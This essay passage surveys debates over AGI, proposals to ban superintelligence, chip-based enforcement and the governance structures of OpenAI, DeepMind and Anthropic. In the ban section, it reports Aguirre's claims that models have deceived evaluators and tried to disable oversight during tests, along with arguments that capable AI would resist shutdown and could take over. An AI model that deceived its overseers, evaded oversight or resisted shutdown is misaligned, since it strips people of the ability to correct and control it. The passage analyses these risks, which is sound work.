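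*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, replies that Chen and colleagues have weakened the original meaning of AGI and confused test scores with intelligence. In one experiment it cites, people and language models often agreed on whether a news source was reliable, but people tended to withhold judgment when the evidence was thin, while the models remained confident. Other parts of the reply have dated quickly. It played down AI proofs of some open mathematical problems as recombinations of known techniques, but by September OpenAI had disclosed its proposed solution to Navier–Stokes, a much harder problem.

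Few of the criticisms depended on AGI being unattainable. Gebru and Torres did call AGI an imagined system, and Jaiswal reports their view that earlier attempts to build it had largely failed. That part of their case is now much weaker. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' comparison with expert systems implied that industry might be investing in another dead end. General models have been more successful as engineering than that, although nobody knows what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

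The illusion of consensus has persisted. Mitchell told Hendrix in March 2025 that organisations would soon declare AGI achieved because so much money depended on it. Eighteen months later, Brockman and Huang declared it achieved without defining it. Marcus and the AGI Society objected within days, so the illusion is probably weaker inside the field than outside it. But researchers can be inconsistent about the term too. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues first define AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Yet when critics raise tasks that need a body, Chen and colleagues call the demand a bias towards humans.

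As machines have improved, the value judgments hidden in definitions of human-level AI have become more important. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that "matching humans at most tasks" leaves open which tasks count and which humans set the standard. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, common definitions dropped physical tasks when machines kept struggling to handle objects, and eventually covered only what a person can do at a computer. Such a definition leaves out most of nursing because machines are bad at it, although patients need nurses as much as ever.

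The "goal lottery", in which incentives, circumstances or luck lead researchers to adopt goals regardless of merit, persists in the competition for high benchmark scores. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubted that even the ARC benchmarks would avoid this problem. In September 2026, the higher of Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 became far better known than the lower one, which was meant for comparing models.

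Progress in AI has reduced the problem of bad science in some areas but not in others. If a computer can check a proof, the vagueness of the researchers' larger goal doesn't matter, but claims that a model has imagination or understanding are as hard to test as before. The objection about generality debt rested partly on a prediction that vague aims would produce poor engineering, and the systems now work better than that prediction implied. But someone still has to decide what each system is for, and many companies leave that to their customers.

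Success strengthens the objection about exclusion more than any other. A general system that barely worked would affect few people outside the laboratory, but one that can do most office work affects millions who had no say in whether to build it. Very few organisations can afford to build a rival with a different aim.

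## The case that nobody should build it yet

Critics of AGI as a research goal mostly want laboratories to aim at something else. Another group, which includes some of the scientists behind modern AI, thinks the laboratories may well succeed and wants governments to stop them first. Its argument has four steps:

1. An AI system at or above human level could act against its makers' wishes.
2. No method can show in advance that it will not.
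3. The harm could be irreversible, and it would fall on people who never agreed to the risk.
4. So nobody should build such a system yet.

Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that ChatGPT already disobeys some requests. It refuses to help people make poison, for example, which is deliberate and probably good. A far more capable system would either obey somebody completely or act on its own judgement, and in the latter case nobody would control it. Aguirre expects any capable agent to gather resources and avoid being shut down, since both help with almost any goal. He adds that models have already deceived their evaluators and tried to disable oversight during tests.

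Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect people to keep control of AI systems by ordinary means, such as monitoring them and limiting their permissions. Others doubt that superintelligence is achievable. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records an answer in the House of Lords, apparently from the government, that people still dispute how to define superintelligence and whether it can be built.

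Hardly anyone claims to have a method that would show in advance that a system is safe. Developers train a model by rewarding good answers, which shapes what it does without revealing why. Aguirre compares this to dealing with a psychopath who knows how to behave and does so while it suits him. The laboratories mostly accept that they lack such a method but deny that they need one in advance. They plan to release systems gradually, learn from each one, and use each generation of AI to help align the next.

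Aguirre answers with a story about a fern. The fern charms a six-year-old into looking after it, the child writes instructions for a slightly older child, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Every handover may seem to go well, but the company will serve the fern only if the chief executive happens to care about ferns. The story leaves out that people, unlike the fern, can test the next AI model before relying on it. Whether testing is enough depends on how long people can tell a good result from a faked one.

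Ben Goertzel hopes, without being fully convinced, that a superintelligence would become compassionate, in which case the harm might not come at all. More opponents accept the danger but reject the conclusion that nobody should build it yet, which also depends on a halt being possible and the extra time being useful. Altman denied the first assumption in 2015, when he told Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop AI. Bostrom's calculation of the harm from delay is a reason to doubt that waiting is the safe choice, since people who die in the meantime also suffer an irreversible harm.

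### From "could" to "would"

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth.

People who make this case start from the fact that engineers grow an AI model instead of designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model behaves well, but nobody chooses the motives that produce that behaviour. Evolution shaped people in a similar way. It favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and a taste for sugar helped because sweet food was rich in energy. People now make sweeteners with no energy in them and use contraception. Someone who knew only what evolution was selecting for would not have predicted either. In the same way, a model trained to be helpful might acquire a goal that merely coincided with helpfulness during training.

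A superintelligence with such a goal wouldn't have to hate people to come into conflict with them, because it would need energy and materials that people need too. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that it would win but don't claim to know how, just as a beginner can expect to lose to a strong chess program without being able to predict its moves.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think engineers could not learn from their mistakes in the usual way. A safety method can be tested on a system too weak to take over, but it then has to work the first time on a system that is strong enough. They compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can repair once it has left, and point out that careful engineers have lost several.

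The comparison with evolution is good evidence that a trained system's motives can differ from what the training rewarded, but much weaker evidence of how far they will differ. Developers can, to some extent, look inside a system, choose its training examples and start again after a bad result, none of which evolution could do. Most people also love their children, which is fairly close to what evolution favoured. Death would be nearly certain only if almost every set of motives that training might produce were fatal, and this is the least well supported part of the book. But the four-step argument requires only a serious chance of disaster, so a reader can think Yudkowsky and Soares far too confident and still want a ban.

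### Three versions of a ban

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, is the mildest version of this case. Its signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead.

More than 71,000 people have signed it, including 5,000 through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute lists eight Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, signed. So did Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

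People with such different politics could agree partly because the sentence leaves so much open. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, interprets it as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. On that reading, the ban would hardly affect a laboratory decades away from superintelligence, but it could stop one that was one training run away. The sentence also doesn't specify who would decide when scientists have reached a consensus or how much public support is enough.

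Aguirre would forbid more. He defines AGI by three properties, autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants to keep developers from combining all three at or above the level of the most capable people. A system with only two could be legal. An assistant could be allowed to know as much as any expert in every field as long as a person directed its work, and a self-driving car could be allowed to act alone because it only drives. He would allow people to go further only after they had developed the science and institutions to do so safely and humanity as a whole had deliberately decided to.

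Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt that starts well below the danger point, because nobody knows where that point is. They suggest barring anyone from owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also make it illegal to publish research that makes AI training more efficient. If a country kept building a large data centre in defiance of the agreement and ignored every warning, they would have the other countries destroy it, by force if necessary. They don't set a test for ending the halt. They hope biotechnology might one day produce people intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem, which suggests they expect the halt to last for decades.

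### How far superintelligence is from human level

The Statement does not necessarily rule out building human-level AI, because its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A system that matched the median adult, or even most experts, would fall well short of that.

Whether a ban on superintelligence also covers human-level AI can depend on a few words in its definition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced such a ban in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they issued beforehand, defines superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of people across a broad range of tasks. That definition describes human-level AI. If Jensen Huang was right that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, the bill would have outlawed a product already in use under that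 definition. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill as introduced instead defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields or is able to destroy or disempower humanity.

Many supporters of a ban want it in place before AI reaches human level, because they expect more capable AI to follow quickly. Aguirre concedes that AGI at roughly human level might be manageable, since the world already manages many clever people, but he doesn't expect AI to stay at that level. Competing developers would want something better, and so would customers whose rivals had it. AGI would also be as good at AI research as its makers, so they could use it to develop its successor.

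Suppose human researchers take twelve months to produce a new generation of AI, and each generation doubles the speed of the research behind the next. The following generations take six months, then three, and so on, and the total never exceeds 24 months, however many generations there are. But if six of the original twelve months go on training runs and experiments that greater intelligence cannot shorten, every generation takes at least six months, and ten take about six years. The length of the gap therefore depends on how much of AI research is thinking and how much is waiting for computers.

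People inside the industry take the faster possibility seriously. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, and that people might lose control of the process. Wang sells AI, but his forecast isn't an obvious sales pitch, since he also questioned whether superintelligence was inevitable.

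If the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence is short, a law that begins at superintelligence may apply too late. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has drafted an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* for the British Parliament that addresses this by also making automated AI research a crime. The offence covers AI systems that substantially carry out such research and help to set its direction without a person approving each main stage. A laboratory could commit it with a model far below human level in other respects.

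### The response in London and Washington

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. It defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage British security by disabling or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This avoids comparisons with people and arguments about IQ, but a developer might learn that a system had such power only after building it. The bill therefore also covers warning signs, such as skill at hacking, manipulating people or acquiring money. A company whose work materially improved one of these skills would be presumed to be running a substantial risk of creating superintelligence unless it could show otherwise. Individuals who broke the main prohibition could go to prison for life.

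More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Parliament scheduled the next debate for 13 November, but bills from individual members very rarely become law without the government's support (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

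Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in Congress later that September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development that would last until a new federal department had set safety rules. The House version counts a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations. The permanent ban goes further than the Statement on Superintelligence, under which scientists and the public could eventually allow development to resume.

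President Trump's administration has taken the opposite course with Executive Order 14409, which The Standard reports rules out compulsory licensing of new models before release. At the start of December, Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech. He conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when he will have a Senate majority behind him, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). Some of that majority may not vote for a ban, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

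World leaders also called for restraint at the United Nations in September. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their appeals for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. As of early December, no major government had adopted a ban.

### Could anyone enforce it?

Software is easy to copy and hide, so a ban on AI programs alone would be nearly impossible to enforce. Aguirre proposes controlling the hardware instead. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. A government can count them much as inspectors count uranium-enrichment centrifuges.

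The chips can also help with enforcement. A regulator could check a chip's location by requesting a signed message and timing the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Other features could stop a chip from connecting to unapproved chips, or make it shut down unless the regulator keeps renewing its licence. Aguirre would use such controls to limit both the total computation used to train a model and the speed at which the finished system can run.

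He admits that the limits would become less effective over time. In image recognition, the computation needed to get the same result has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that rate held for the most capable systems, developers would need nearly 100 times less computation after five years (2.5⁵ ≈ 98), and a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 10²³ to keep out the same systems. The House bill allows for this by having the head of the new department adjust the threshold every year, but lowering it would affect more ordinary users. The falling need for computation is also why Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban the research itself. Such a ban would be far harder to enforce and would make people criminals for publishing mathematics.

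The manufacturing bottleneck may not last either. American export controls have given China a strong reason to make its own chips. A ban that relied on hardware could probably work for some years if the United States and China both wanted it to, but it couldn't hold indefinitely without some other way to detect dangerous work.

### Would cheats win?

Critics of the American bill warn that slowing down would make the country less competitive. The more serious version of this worry is that law-abiding countries would stop and the least scrupulous one would build superintelligence alone.

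Aguirre replies that a country that cheated would gain much less than it hoped. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds one loses along with everyone else. He compares this to the later Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that neither could win a nuclear war and agreed to cut their arsenals. Even an obedient AGI would give its owner lasting dominance only if the owner stopped every rival from building another. Nuclear-armed rivals who saw this coming might resort to sabotage or war.

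This reply works only on governments that share Aguirre's view of the danger. Let W be what a government thinks it would gain from a superintelligence it could control, L what it would lose in a catastrophe, and p the chance of catastrophe. Ignoring the ban looks worthwhile if

(1 − p) · W > p · L, or equivalently p < W/(W + L).

If the loss would be ten times the gain, a government will be tempted to cheat whenever it puts the risk below one in eleven, or about 9%. Soares contrasted two estimates of the risk, about 5% and at least 50%. A government that accepted the first would want to cheat, and one that accepted the second would not. Inspections can remove fear as a motive for cheating by reassuring governments that their rivals are complying, but they don't remove ambition. A ban would therefore need either wide agreement about the risk or penalties large enough to deter governments that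 disagree.

Several laboratory leaders have said that they would accept a slowdown if everyone else did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's office, quotes Hassabis and Amodei to this effect. Such promises are easy to make while no general agreement exists, but they suggest that fear of rivals is part of the reason the laboratories continue.

### What the world would give up

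A ban would also postpone any benefits of superintelligence. In the *Engineering the future* section of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes that people keep building every other kind of AI. He thinks powerful tools under human direction could supply most of what people want from AGI, including new medicines and faster science. If he is right, little would be lost by waiting. But if only a fully autonomous system could defeat ageing, for example, many people would die who might have lived, and the number would grow the longer the ban lasted.

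None of the three proposals sets a date, and the Statement's condition of scientific consensus on safety could take especially long to meet. Anthropic's founders argued that some safety problems appear only in very capable systems. If so, a ban might prevent scientists from studying the systems they had to agree about, and they would never reach consensus. Supporters can reply that laboratories still have plenty to learn from their existing models, which they do not fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares would go further and say that an experiment is no use if a bad result kills the experimenters. Both replies are reasonable, but neither explains how scientists would come to agree that an untried system was safe, so a ban with that condition could easily become permanent by default.

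### Who would police the police?

An authority that could switch off AI chips anywhere in the world could abuse that power to favour certain companies, spy on users or exempt the armed forces it answered to. The governments best placed to run it are also the most likely to want a superintelligence of their own.

Aguirre would limit what the authority could see. Chips would report how much computation they had done, but not the data or the model, and outsiders could inspect the reporting software. He also suggests requiring signatures from several governors before a chip can keep running. If three of five governors had to sign, no single country could license a secret project for itself or shut down everyone else's computers. Three is a compromise, because requiring all five signatures would make cheating much harder but would let any one governor cut off the world's supply of computing power.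 ControlAI's draft binds the British state as well as companies, so ministers could not lawfully build systems they had forbidden others to build.

Supporters also point out that power could be concentrated without a ban, because a few companies might control systems that do most of the world's work. This comparison is fair as long as the authority stays within its limits. An authority that only capped computing power would resemble existing inspectors of nuclear material, which citizens can tolerate. One that also decided which research people could publish, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, would be much harder to accept, particularly for anyone who thinks the risk is nearer 5% than 50%.

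## Can an organisation's legal form hold it to its mission?

Without a ban, the public depends largely on the laboratories to keep their promises. The founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all worried that good intentions might not last once large sums of money were involved, so they looked for legal structures that would hold their organisations to their mission even if later managers or investors wanted something else. OpenAI has since changed its structure twice, DeepMind's founders never got the structure they wanted, and Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026.

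### What each form binds, and who can enforce it

An American charity has no owners. Its directors must use its money and property for its stated purpose and may not share out profits. They can set up a business or sell one, as long as the charity gets fair value. If they break these rules, the state's attorney general can take them to court and the tax authorities can withdraw the charity's tax exemption. Members of the public usually cannot sue, and donors can do so only in limited circumstances, so enforcement falls mainly to a few officials, even when the charity's purpose is to benefit all of humanity.

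In a capped-profit company, investors' returns stop at a fixed multiple of their investment and the excess goes to a non-profit. No statute defines this form. OpenAI coined the term in 2019 for a set of agreements between its business, its investors and the non-profit that controlled the business. The non-profit could object if investors took more than the cap allowed, but the parties could also agree to change the cap.

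A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Delaware law, under which many large American companies are registered, also requires directors to consider everyone the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, states the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so many investors could sue.

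Shareholders who sued a board for turning down a profitable but dangerous product would probably lose. The law protects any board decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so foolish that no sensible person would approve it. The same protection makes it hard to punish a board that releases such a product.

A trust that elects directors influences a company less directly. The trustees use a special share to choose some of the directors, and the board appoints or dismisses the chief executive. The trustees have no vote on individual products. Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries who could complain if the trustees neglected that aim. Whether anyone else could depends largely on the trust agreement.

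### OpenAI as a charity and a capped-profit company

OpenAI's founders registered it in Delaware as a non-profit in December 2015. They and their backers pledged $1 billion, but only about $130 million arrived in donations, including $38 million from Elon Musk. By 2017 the founders had realised they would need billions of dollars for computing power, far more than donors were likely to give. In early 2018, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), Musk proposed to take control by holding a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by making OpenAI part of his car company, Tesla. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever turned him down, and he left the board.

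In March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company under the non-profit's control. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later ones. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If her share of the profits exceeded that, the non-profit would get the excess; otherwise it would get nothing from her stake. The cap would matter only if returns were extraordinarily high, which OpenAI's founders thought AGI might make possible.

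OpenAI added other protections. Investors had to accept that the company's duty to its Charter came before their returns, and OpenAI advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

In 2023 journalists reported that OpenAI had loosened its cap on investors' returns, letting it rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would exceed 600-fold after ten years (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). The donors who had funded the early research had no vote on the change.

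### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 four of the non-profit's six directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They did not need approval from anyone else, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

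Microsoft soon offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Many also hoped to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's departure put that deal in doubt. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for him to return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind and signed the letter.

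The structure had formally worked as intended, since directors who did not answer to investors had removed Altman, a chief executive they no longer trusted. But nearly all the staff were ready to follow him, which would have left the non-profit in control of a company with almost no employees. The directors had given hardly any reasons for their decision, so employees had little reason to support them. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events and concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board that month.

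The board said its complaint was about honesty and denied that a particular safety concern had prompted the decision. The episode is therefore better evidence about who held power at OpenAI than about whether its legal form could have stopped an unsafe product.

### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's next investors wanted ordinary shares. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. The Japanese group SoftBank, which led a much larger round in 2025, could reduce its contribution if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the charity should keep a large shareholding but give up control of the company. Former employees, other charities and Musk objected. In May 2025 OpenAI said the charity would stay in control, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware,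 where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it has its headquarters.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit took the name OpenAI Foundation. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, the foundation kept control and Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company just afterwards. The foundation received about 26%, then worth some $130 billion, and a warrant entitling it to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' returns.

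If OpenAI paid out an extra $100 billion after every investor had reached the cap, the old terms would have given the non-profit all of it. The new terms would give it about $26 billion, plus whatever the warrant added. The non-profit would do better under the new terms if OpenAI became a good business but never made investors 100 times their money. Giving up part of its claim on an extreme success is odd for an organisation that expects to build AGI, because the cap existed to keep a few investors from taking the gains from such a success.

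The attorneys general allowed the restructuring on several conditions:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety and security committee stays within the foundation and can stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he may observe the company's meetings.
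- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of important changes to its governance.

The second condition is stricter than ordinary public benefit law, which would let directors weigh a danger against the profit from accepting it. The arrangement's weak point is that nearly the same people sat on both boards when it began. Directors who have just approved a launch for the company are unlikely to block it on behalf of the foundation. Two foundation directors who were not on the company's board could object but could not win a vote.

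OpenAI may soon have public shareholders too. On 8 June 2026, the company said it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the American financial regulator but had not decided on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). SmartAsset cites reports that Altman thinks a listing unlikely before 2027, and that OpenAI expects to spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in from 2026 to 2030. A listing would not by itself remove the foundation's appointment powers, but it would give many more people a financial reason to want them weakened.

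### The life and death of the AGI clause

The AGI clause was meant to deny Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, commercial rights to AGI. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. OpenAI's board would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. If it had, the non-profit could have used AGI for the public without having to consider Microsoft's returns.

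The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it for as long as possible. A judge could hardly have used the Charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" to settle a dispute between them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording through OpenAI's announcements and press reports. In December 2024, journalists revealed that the two companies had agreed the year before on a test of $100 billion in profits. That sum was the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive under their caps. A profit figure was much easier to apply than the Charter's phrase, but this one meant that the investors would lose control of AGI only once it could generate enough profit to pay them in full.

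In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. They also reduced the effect that reaching AGI would have on Microsoft's rights. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. On 27 February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged.

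Two months later, on 27 April, they announced new terms. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total limit, and these payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the technology site The Verge took this phrase to mean that the clause no longer applied. This is not explicit in the passages Willison quotes, but Brockman's remark in September that the term AGI no longer affected the agreement supports their interpretation.

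Within five months, the removal allowed Brockman to treat the arrival of AGI as a matter of personal opinion. Under the October 2025 terms, the expert panel would have had to apply a definition to any formal declaration and decide whether it was correct. Nobody outside the two companies had a right to insist on keeping the panel, although the clause was supposedly there for the public's benefit.

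### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of having "stolen a charity" by using his donations to build a business that made them rich. He also sued Microsoft for its alleged part. OpenAI answered that he wanted to damage a competitor to his company xAI. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* reports that he asked for the removal of Altman and Brockman and for more than $100 billion, to be paid to OpenAI's non-profit arm rather than to him.

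The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, the day the AGI clause ended. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it, but she accepted it as the court's own and dismissed his claims.

The cut-off dates for the three claims were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. Jurors concluded that any harm to Musk came before these dates, and he should have acted sooner if he knew or reasonably should have known about it. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) notes that the court therefore did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. The verdict also did not resolve the argument by OpenAI's lawyers that no binding agreement to remain purely non-profit ever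 existed.

Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. International Business Times Australia reports that xAI has already appealed to the same court over a separate accusation, that OpenAI stole trade secrets about data centres. If the Ninth Circuit agreed that Musk had sued in time, another court would still have to decide whether OpenAI had broken any promise.

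Time limits on lawsuits make a mission harder to enforce, because an organisation can drift from its purpose over many years, in steps that each look small or necessary. A donor who sues after the first step will struggle to show much harm, but one who waits until the harm is obvious may find that the time limit began running years earlier. OpenAI created its capped-profit arm in 2019, Musk sued in 2024, and OpenAI removed the caps in 2025.

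### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders tried to secure their company's independence after they had sold it. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for about $650 million, the founders got Google to promise not to use their technology for military purposes and to set up an ethics board. Google never published the names of the members, and outsiders learned almost nothing about the board's work.

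Over the following years the founders negotiated for more independence. They wanted a structure like those non-profits use, with independent people overseeing the technology, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google would have continued to fund DeepMind under this structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had refused and that DeepMind's leaders had told staff that talks had ended. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and in 2025 it dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

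By the time DeepMind's founders asked, they had little to bargain with. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and its accounts for that year show that Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. The founders could threaten to leave, but Google would have kept the company, its research and its computers. They had been in a stronger position in 2014, when at least one other company was interested in buying DeepMind. They could have asked then for a binding charter that somebody outside Google was entitled to enforce, though Google might have refused to pay for a laboratory it could not control, or offered much less.

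### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, so they knew how its structure worked. They registered Anthropic as a public benefit corporation and in 2023 added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds Class T stock, which lets the trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors. They could elect one at first, but the number was to grow in stages to a majority of the board.

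*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous account of the arrangement before the listing, reports that in early October 2026 the trustees had the right to elect four of seven directors. Common shareholders elected two, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, and investors with a class of preferred shares elected one. But one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. Until the trustees filled it, Dario Amodei, who as chief executive could usually break a tie, had the deciding vote whenever the three directors they had chosen disagreed with the other three.

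Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, was one of the first five but left in 2024. By late October 2026, four of the five places were filled by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This seems to fit the trustees' backgrounds, though people who have run large institutions may be better than specialists at standing up to a chief executive.

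A more serious worry is that somebody could override the trust. In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, on terms that Anthropic had not published. By October 2026 loops had found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished. Another unpublished contract, the Voting Agreement, might restrict whom the trustees can appoint. Trustees who know that shareholders can abolish the trust may avoid provoking them, even if they never use that power.

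Since the listing on 19 November, Anthropic's seven founders have shared control of a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The public's shares carry at most 49.9%, however many Anthropic sells. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders decide by majority how to cast their vote. If they can't agree, the special share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The founders' share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

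New investors therefore have almost no formal way to push Anthropic off its mission. The listing strengthened the founders instead, and the trust's majority of four seats out of seven may be less secure than it looks. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly machine-written summary of a Canadian television report, says that one of the trust's four directors can be appointed or removed only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) adds that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's usual rules to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. If the summary is accurate, the trustees can fill only three seats freely, and the founders can block the candidate who would give the trustees a majority.

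Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders have their own class of shares, which carries votes only on certain matters. The power to overrule the trust might be a sensible safeguard against trustees who behave badly. Employees can also have influence without a formal vote, as OpenAI's staff did when they helped to defeat the board in November 2023. Anthropic's employees also own shares in the company, and might not support trustees who wanted to delay a valuable product.

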